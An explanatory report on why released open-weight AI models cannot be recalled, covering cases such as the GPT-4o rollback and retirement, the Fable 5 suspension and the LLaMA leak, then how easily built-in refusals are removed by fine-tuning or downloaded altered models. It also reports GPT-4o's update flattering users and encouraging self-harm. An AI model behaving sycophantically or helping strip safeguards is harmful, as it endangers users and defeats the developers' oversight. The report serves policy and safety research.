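# Why released AI models cannot be recalled, and how they can be copied, reverse engineered and tampered with

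## What does it mean to recall an AI model?

The AI model behind a chatbot or image generator is a very large set of numbers that its developer produces through training. Some developers keep the numbers on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. Others publish the numbers, so anyone can download and run the model. Recalling a model means taking the copies that other people already have out of use.

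A developer can switch off a model that has never left its servers, because no one else has a copy. Once a model is published, there may be millions of copies on machines the developer doesn't know about. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw a week later, it can take down the download page, but the existing copies will keep working. Many people who understand this still favour publication, some of them partly because it is permanent.

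### A model is a file

These numbers are called weights. When someone types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. Training on many examples sets the weights and therefore the model's behaviour, according to a 2024 report on widely available weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). For a language model, roughly, the developer starts with weights that produce gibberish, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment a little more likely. Training repeats this over trillions of fragments. Training the leading models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by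 more than 100 experts.

All that money is spent to produce a file of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta published, has about 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on an external hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. A copy is exact, so it behaves as the original does, and it works without any connection to the developer.

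Someone who has a model's file may not have the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the graphics processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally cost $200,000 or more, even if the model is compressed. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, runs on a personal computer. Authorities therefore have some leverage over larger models. As NTIA pointed out, large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator who can be sent a takedown request.

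Most published models are "open-weight" rather than fully "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This matters for transparency but hardly affects recall, because the weights are enough to run and change the model.

### How models reach their users

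The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the provider controls. Users have no direct access to them and use the model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). Some providers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, but they do it on their own machines and can refuse a customer.

A user of an open-weight model downloads the file and can then run it in several ways. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish running the model on one's own computer, on rented general-purpose cloud machines, and on a platform that specialises in hosting models. Only the specialised platform's operator can be expected to know which model a customer is running.

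A developer can also ship a model inside a product, such as a phone or an app that works offline. The developer has not offered the weights to anyone, but the file containing them is stored on the customer's device. How much control the manufacturer still has over the model depends on whether the device connects to its servers and accepts updates, and on whether anyone has extracted the file.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical threshold where a model's weights become publicly available. Until then, the developer can update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down, but it can do none of these things to a copy that someone has downloaded.

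### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Part of the reason is where the safeguards are. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separates defences inside the model from defences around it. A developer can build a safeguard into the weights by removing hazardous material from the training data, or by refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A provider can add defences around the model by filtering questions and answers, checking who the customer is, and monitoring for suspicious patterns of use.

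Companies that host leading models use several layers of safeguards. Publishing a model removes, almost by definition, the safeguards outside the model's weights. A content filter, for example, is a separate program that anyone running the model on their own computer can leave switched off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls such tools trivial to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees. Safeguards in the weights remain when the file is copied, but further training can undo them too.

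Filters are still useful for open models, although they only work if whoever runs the model keeps them on. The UK AI Security Institute thinks they are worth releasing alongside the weights because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and because companies that build products on the model can adopt them.

### Withdrawal, recall, rollback and patch

People use "recall" loosely for several different acts, and a good deal of confusion follows.

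A developer withdraws a model by ceasing to serve it or taking down the download, which does not affect copies that others already hold. A recall takes those copies out of use. A rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, and a patch repairs the current version, for instance by adjusting a filter or retraining the weights.

Withdrawing a hosted model achieves nearly everything a recall would, because users hold no copies, and rollback is routine. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year and which was being downloaded more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published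 a better version and asked everyone to switch.

The developer of an open-weight model can recall it only by asking users to stop using it. Bengio and colleagues observe that a model's host can roll out a fix to every user, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Until companies that have built the model into their products update it, those products will have its flaws.

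Removing published weights from sites such as Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, still makes them hard for casual users to find, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many would-be misusers. But a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere, and some releases never depended on a central site. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system designed to avoid control by any one party, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other.

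A licence is an even weaker control, because it can forbid a use without preventing it. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

### What a developer can still do after release

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the controls that a model's host keeps: monitoring usage, imposing rate limits, detecting anomalies, revoking access, updating safeguards, investigating abuse and discontinuing the model. The host has none of these controls over a copy that someone has downloaded. Toh and Jain argue for restricting access to the most powerful systems, but defenders of open release do not generally dispute this loss of control.

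Recall is less clear-cut for models inside products. Solaiman and colleagues say that powerful on-device models are hard to monitor. Most of the other entries in the right-hand column below are inferences from how software updates generally work.

| Control | Hosted by a provider | Published as weights | Shipped in a device or app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | No, unless the copy runs on a platform that cooperates | Only what the product reports back; nothing while it is offline |
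| Limit use | Yes, by account or by volume | No, with the same exception | Only if the product checks limits itself or asks a server |
| Revoke one user's access | Yes | No, once the user has a copy | Only if the product needs an account or a licence check |
| Update filters and other outer safeguards | Yes, for everyone at once | The developer can offer them; users may ignore them | Through a software update, if the device accepts it |
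| Patch or roll back the weights | Yes, for everyone at once | The developer can publish another version; old copies remain | Through a software update, if the device accepts it |
| Discontinue the model | Yes | New downloads from cooperating sites stop; copies keep working | Sales stop; installed copies keep working unless the maker built in a remote switch |

If somebody extracts the weights from a device and passes them on, the right-hand column turns into the middle one.

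The column of yeses shows what a host can do, but a host may do it badly. Solaiman and colleagues point to the costs of managing a heavily used service, and to filters that block innocent requests and drive users away. These abilities also give the host power over its customers. It can monitor everything, which is a worry for anyone sending in confidential material, and it can replace the model overnight, which can break a product built on it.

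### The five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 that included critics and supporters of open release, tried to get the argument onto firmer ground by listing what actually sets open models apart. They found five properties:

1. Broader access. Once the weights are widely available, a rule about who may have them is difficult to enforce. Lack of skill or computing power still keeps some people out.
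2. Greater customizability. Users can fine-tune the model, compress it or remove parts of it. Some hosts allow fine-tuning, but on narrower terms and usually at a higher price.
3. Local adaptation and inference. Inference means running a finished model. Users can do it on their own hardware without sending data to the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance.
4. Inability to rescind access. The developer and the distribution sites can stop further downloads. They cannot revoke existing copies, and users can pass these on over the developer's objections.
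5. Inability to monitor or moderate use. By default the developer sees nothing of what people do with the model. Specialised hosting platforms could help, since they know what they are running.

The list includes things people like about open weights and things that alarm them, and it is hard to keep one set without the other. A hospital can run a model on patient records in private because the developer cannot monitor how it is used. The same freedom to change the weights lets people adapt a model to a neglected language or train away its refusals.

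Some people value property four too. Researchers need a fixed model so that others can repeat their experiments, and Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies undermine this by regularly retiring hosted models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute says one benefit of open weights is a dependable base that providers cannot change or deprecate. Hobbyists and developers also value this dependability. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online community for running models at home, found that reliability and privacy were among members' main reasons for choosing open models.

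### What exactly is irreversible

"Open release is irreversible" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

In the plainest sense, a released model cannot be recalled because copies of its files continue to exist. This is almost certainly true of any model whose weights have been widely downloaded. The copies may matter less over time, since a model that was impressive three years ago may interest nobody today. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers can speed this up by replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one that people would rather use.

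An ability can also spread, so recalling one model does little to remove it once several developers know how to produce it. The UK AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on simulated hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In the institute's 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. A company could therefore withdraw a hosted model completely and find much the same skill in a free download half a year later. The measurements cover only cyber skills, and the institute cautions that they do not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

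Recalling a model does not undo the effects it has already had. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it did not undo the conversations people had held with the faulty version or whatever they did afterwards. Hosting a model protects against this only by giving the developer a chance to stop sooner. Good effects last as well. For example, a program that someone wrote with a model's help keeps running after the model is gone.

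Only the persistence of copies is unique to releasing a model's weights. Arguments about open release often rely on the risks of reverse engineering and tampering, which hosted models also face to some degree.

### Opening later, closing never

A developer that hosts a model can still publish its weights later, but one that has published the weights cannot go back to offering only hosted access. This is the reasoning behind staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and observes the effects of each step before taking the next. Irreversibility also matters for policy. NTIA reasoned that restrictions on availability work best on models that have not yet been released, but noted that the evidence to justify a restriction may appear only after release.

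Delaying a release keeps a developer's options open, but it also denies others the access they would have used to study the model, find its flaws or adapt it to their own languages. Customers who depend on a hosted model face the opposite problem, since they cannot bring it back once the provider retires it. A provider that can shut off a model is a single point of failure, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* credits open models with reducing such points and distributing power.

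How much the asymmetry should matter depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. Toh and Jain want frontier weights kept from public download but would publish low-capability models freely. The remaining disagreement is about the strongest models and how much one more release adds to what people can already get.

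## Has anyone managed to withdraw a released model?

Companies routinely withdraw hosted models, sometimes within hours. No developer is publicly known to have recalled weights that many strangers had already downloaded. But failed attempts have made some models harder to get, and some successful withdrawals were less complete than they looked.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out its flattering update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

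OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company reversed the update. Staff watched the feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a provider puts before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

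Users didn't have to do anything. No one outside OpenAI could access the faulty version anymore, and OpenAI restored the older one from a copy it had kept.

The company also explained how it came to release the update. During training, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people tend to reward agreement. Together with other changes, this weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Before launch, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but a trial with a small group of users had gone well, so OpenAI released it. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

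With a hosted model, this mistake lasted less than a week. Being able to reverse a release may also make a company more willing to launch with unresolved doubts, though one episode isn't enough evidence to tell.

### Retiring a model that people wanted to keep

Removing GPT-4o altogether was harder than rolling it back, for non-technical reasons. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with a demonstration in which it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT for most users. Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days by then.

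Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying customers could have the model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from that week and the days around it. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and roughly 13% described depending on it for work. Users, especially paying ones, also resented having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of what upset the most vocal users than of how many people were upset.

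GPT-4o was only partly available even after its return. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. A host can therefore withdraw a model from some conversations and keep it in others.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had taken on the qualities people missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

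The protests were larger this time, but OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o in February. Wu gathered 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and the number per day peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 28% said there was no equivalent alternative. This percentage is approximate because Wu had an AI model sort the posts, and nearly a quarter of those with usable content fitted none of the themes.

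The retirement was also more gradual than the announcement might suggest. The dates below come from Wu, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and OpenAI's list of model shutdowns.

| Way of reaching GPT-4o | When it ended |
|---|---|
| Default model in ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 |
| Optional model in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026, after the removal and return of August 2025 |
| API version that followed the updates in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
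| Custom assistants of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| Two fixed API versions dating from 2024 | Due to end on 14 January 2027 |

People who missed GPT-4o in March 2026 could therefore still pay to use one of the 2024 versions through the API. But they couldn't get the later model that many of them had been talking to in ChatGPT because, as Wu points out, OpenAI never offered a fixed copy of it.

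OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last two versions, but now promises in its policy to give at least six months for generally available models. It also says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who tried to preserve GPT-4o by setting up their own versions on their computers through the API, which still left them dependent on the company they were trying to escape. Someone could train another model to imitate GPT-4o's answers, and the imitation might outlast the original, but it would be a different model. A person who had downloaded an open-weight model before its developer stopped supporting it could have kept the file.

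### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. Both models became unavailable three days later.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order, issued under export-control powers, to cut off all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept running.

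Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced an interruption too, even if all their staff were American. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to look for internal tools and customer services that called the model indirectly. Anthropic could disable the model worldwide in an evening, but it couldn't apply the narrower restriction the government had asked for.

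The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. With their technique, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, reporting that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. One of them was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models. If Anthropic is right, the government suspended a hosted model over an ability people could still get from a model they can download for free.

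A similarly detailed account from the government would help, because the order did not explain the security concern and most of what the public knows about the incident comes from Anthropic, the company with the strongest reason to minimise it. Anthropic also objected to the principle, arguing that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

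On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June. The public could use Fable 5 from 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The main change Anthropic describes was to a safeguard around the model. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of harmful use. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

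The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in ordinary programming work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the relaunch, some users were complaining about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. The article discloses that the company's co-founder sits on Amazon's board.

For nearly three weeks, the public could not get Fable 5 from anyone. It returned with different safeguards, and customers can no longer use the June configuration, even if they preferred it. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the order arrived, and they could have run their copies without the new classifier.

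### What a recall needs

Companies can also recall products that customers already have, such as cars. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles in the United States because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to make sure that drivers kept paying attention. Tesla added alerts and checks through an over-the-air software update, so owners didn't have to take their cars to a garage.

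Tesla could do this because it knew who had the cars and could update them remotely. Registration records link each car's identification number to an owner whom the manufacturer can write to, and the cars connect to Tesla's servers and install the software it sends. A site that hosts an AI model, by contrast, can count downloads but can't track who has passed the file on, and an ordinary file of weights doesn't check for updates.

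Tesla's recalls also work better because an owner who likes the old software can't make copies of the car. If 1% of owners never install an update, about 1% of the cars remain faulty, which is bad for those owners and anyone near them but a good result overall.

Even with these advantages, the recall didn't go perfectly. An update can fail to fix a problem even if it reaches every holder, and in April 2024 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate, after further crashes involving updated cars. The regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

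### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for access, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research, so Meta had a list of who held the models. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files over BitTorrent. After that, Meta could no longer rely on its list to know who had them.

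Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed a project that helped people download the leaked files. The requests made LLaMA harder to find on mainstream sites, and companies had good legal reason not to build a business on a leaked copy. Some research groups that had fine-tuned LLaMA respected the licence by publishing only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so that users would have to get the originals separately.

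The leaked LLaMA files stayed available because BitTorrent has no central server that could delete them for everyone. By the middle of March, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops.

NTIA also warns, citing press coverage of the LLaMA leak, that someone can strip the safeguards from an open model and freely distribute the result. A search for exact matches with the original file would miss these altered copies.

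In July 2023 Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. After that, Meta had little reason to pursue copies of the older model. The leak had ended Meta's control over LLaMA, but it's hard to say how much the leak influenced the decision to publish Llama 2, since Meta had commercial and scientific reasons to do so anyway.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

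Runway put the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. The licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute the model, subject to restrictions on harmful uses, so Runway could not claim, as Meta could with LLaMA, that people were sharing it without permission. Stability AI, which had also worked on Stable Diffusion, asked Hugging Face to take the model down and then withdrew its request.

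In August 2024 Runway deleted the model's page without giving a detailed public explanation. Critics had been calling on sites to stop distributing the model, partly because people had used it to make child sexual abuse images.

Old links to the model on Runway's page stopped working, and programs that automatically downloaded it from there failed until somebody changed the address. A beginner following a two-year-old tutorial may well have given up.

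But other users put a copy on another Hugging Face page, where they described it as a mirror of the deleted original with no connection to Runway. The many models that people had made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 also stayed online, and a fully fine-tuned version contains a complete set of weights. Runway had no control over other people's copies.

Hugging Face had more power here than the model's publisher, because it could have deleted the mirror along with the original and watched for new uploads. That would have made the model harder to find, although people could still have shared the weights elsewhere.

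### The models that Civitai banned

Civitai is a website where people share image models, including small add-on files that teach a general model to draw one style, object or person. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and with new laws on the way, it banned models and images that depicted real people. Unlike Runway, Civitai was removing a whole category of files that its users had made.

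This probably affected casual users more than the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. Civitai had made it easy to search for such models, look at sample pictures and see which ones other people recommended. A file re-uploaded elsewhere usually loses most of that. People whose likenesses had been on the site also no longer had to find and report each model there separately.

The files were easy to save, though, because an add-on of this kind is far smaller than the model it modifies. Anyone who had downloaded one before the ban could upload it again. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that people had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

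Civitai's ban did not recall the models, since copies survive on other sites, but it could still have been worthwhile. To judge how much harm it prevented, we would need to know how many people gave up looking for a copy, and the number of surviving copies doesn't measure that.

### Why one surviving copy is enough

A simple calculation shows why recalling public weights is so difficult. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a model, its developer asks them all to delete it, and each independently does so with a probability of 0.99. The probability that every copy is deleted is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

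The chance that the first two holders both delete their copies is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. For all 1,000, it is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004.

If 1,000 people each hold a copy of a model, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that no copy survives is roughly one in 23,000. On average, ten copies survive, and anyone who still has one can make another thousand.

With the same 99% compliance, the chance that no copy survives is about 90% for ten holders and 37% for a hundred. Suspending a hosted model works partly because few organisations hold it. Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's own services and through three large cloud companies, all of which had contracts with Anthropic.

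Persuading people harder doesn't help much once a thousand people hold copies. For an even chance of eliminating every copy, each holder would have to be about 99.93% likely to comply. For a 99% chance, each would have to be about 99.999% likely to comply, which allows only about one failure in 100,000 requests.

The assumptions are artificial, and holders don't really decide independently. One company might keep copies on hundreds of machines and delete them all with a single instruction, so those copies would depend on one decision. A complete recall is therefore more likely than calculated.

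But differences between holders make a complete recall less likely. A hospital that receives a warning from the developer will probably comply. Someone who wants the model because it is dangerous probably won't, and may be the person the developer most wants to reach. If one holder is certain to refuse, the chance of a complete recall is zero even if everyone else complies.

More importantly, the calculation only covers whether any copy survives, which isn't always what matters. A copy on a forgotten hard drive harms nobody. In its comments to NTIA, GitHub argued that even publicly posted material is obscure by default, and that whether it becomes widely available depends on the platforms that help people find and share it. If a site removed a model from its search results and download pages, 999 out of 1,000 casual users might give up, even though the model still existed. Removal could therefore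 greatly reduce a risk that grows with the number of people who misuse a model, but it would be much less reassuring if a single capable group could do catastrophic damage.

The calculation also treats everyone who has the file as able to use it. That's nearly true for a model small enough to run on a laptop. But few people own the hardware to run a very large one, so a thousand people might have the weights while only a few dozen could run the full model, some of them on rented machines whose operators can be sent a takedown request. Withdrawing the model from those few dozen is easier than withdrawing it from all thousand, as long as none of the others gets the hardware or makes a smaller version that works well enough.

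## How easily can the safeguards of a published model be removed?

Someone with a copy of a published model, even one that has since been withdrawn, can remove its built-in refusals for anywhere from almost nothing to a few thousand dollars. Giving the model dangerous abilities it never had is much harder, though it's easy to confuse the two.

### Why refusal training is shallow

A language model gets its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of its training. What it learns about chemistry is spread across billions of weights and can help a student or a poisoner. Refusal training comes later and is far smaller in scale. The developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, which shifts the weights until a refusal becomes the most likely reply, without necessarily removing its knowledge of chemistry.

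In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that most of the difference lay in the first few words of an answer. The trained model is far more likely to open with an apology, but later in the answer it behaves much as it did before the training. To undo this, an attacker only has to get the model to start answering instead of refusing, because it can already produce the rest.

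As early as 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics card and less than $200 to modify the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

### Filters, refusals and new abilities

Zhang, following Casper and colleagues, writes that an attacker can switch off the filters around a published model, train away its refusals, or add harmful abilities.

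Switching off filters takes no skill. Undoing refusals requires changing the weights, but an attacker can download a copy that somebody else has already changed. To add an ability, the attacker has to train the model, which takes good training material, computing power and enough knowledge to tell whether what the model has learnt is correct.

Removing a model's refusals does not add to its knowledge. If a small model's information about how a pathogen spreads is muddled, the altered version's answers will be muddled too. The danger of the altered version therefore depends mostly on the knowledge the developer left in the weights, which is why some developers try to keep hazardous material out of the training data.

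### Losing safeguards by accident

People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Fine-tuning it on ordinary collections of helpful questions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it answered from roughly one in twenty to roughly one in three. Llama 2 also got worse, though it answered a smaller share than GPT-3.5 Turbo both before and after. The paper also showed that ten harmful examples and a few dollars were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards deliberately.

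A likely explanation is that training material of this kind consists almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so the model gets no practice in declining requests and its shallow habit of doing so fades.

He, Xia and Henderson confirmed in 2024 that training on innocuous-looking examples can weaken a model's safeguards, and found that the choice of examples matters a good deal. A Llama 2 model answered more than 70% of harmful requests after training on 100 such examples picked for their likely effect, compared with under 20% after training on 100 random examples from the same sort of material.

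A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own documents may weaken the model's safeguards, and it won't know unless it tests them again. Fine-tuning sold by a hosting service may have the same effect, but the host can test the customer's model and refuse to serve it.

### Thousands of altered models

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and Alice, an AI safety testing company, tried out models whose refusals had been removed. The newspaper removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using free software and no specialist hardware. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse. The *Irish Times* reprinted the *Financial Times* article as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

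The software's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since 2025, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. By his count, that is an average of about 3,700 downloads per model, but downloads can overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly.

Hugging Face lists a growing number of models under the usual label for those whose refusals have been edited out. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the end of May 2026, reported over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. Later in 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 results for the label.

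These are counts of listings, so one altered model can appear several times, in different compressed sizes and from different uploaders. Models altered in another way may not carry the label and so would be missed. Still, a tenfold rise in about two years is good evidence that making such models has become easy. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, told CBS that every open-weight model has an altered version. That is a fair guess for any popular model, though it can't be true of every obscure one.

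We know much less about how people use altered models. NPR's examples are anecdotal: accounts that claimed to make pornography, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a would-be phone scammer who got a recommendation on a crime forum. Altered models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers want a model that will discuss attacks, and police may want to simulate an attack. The developer of the removal software compares AI to a search engine and objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone may ask.

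Google told the *Financial Times* that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own before release. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said Meta holds back versions that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds adequate safeguards.

### Is the answer any use?

The *Financial Times* tests showed that altered models respond to dangerous requests, but not that the responses help the user. A model that complies may still give a useless answer, or one that the user could have found with a search engine.

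Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. The testers ran equivalent web searches for comparison and counted an answer as real help only if it went beyond what a competent person would have found. About a third of the answers met that standard.

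Two of the models were altered versions that anyone could download. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

Most of the failures, though, came from models that nobody had tampered with. The 27 models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned about the danger but still answered. They complied 42% of the time when the testers gave research as the reason for a request, compared with 17% when the stated purpose was openly harmful. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A developer can evidently publish a model that refuses well when released, even though others may alter it later.

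The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified, and two altered models are too few to establish a general rate. The testers also sent each request only once and didn't argue with refusals, so a persistent user could probably get the unaltered models to comply more often than these figures suggest.

Another way to address the objection is to compare what a model can do with and without its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI called this difference the "safety gap" in 2025. They measured it in biology, chemistry and hacking across two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with between half a billion and 405 billion weights. The gap widened as the models got larger. That makes sense, because a larger model knows more, so removing its refusals exposes more.

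### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how much harm a capable attacker could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers usually report how often a new model refuses requests, but that rate describes only the version they release.

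The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

Further training easily removed one model's refusals. The training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while its performance on difficult science questions held up.

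The researchers next tried to make the model better at biology by training it to search the web and giving it specialist material. This helped, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had learnt something. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the researchers' estimate of expert performance. But the altered version fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on external tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

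They made little or no progress in hacking. They trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its score on professional-level ones rose so little that the change may have been chance. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches. gpt-oss therefore had what Dombrowski and colleagues call a safety gap in biology, but almost none in hacking.

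In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for concern if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that even the altered versions stayed below this threshold. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

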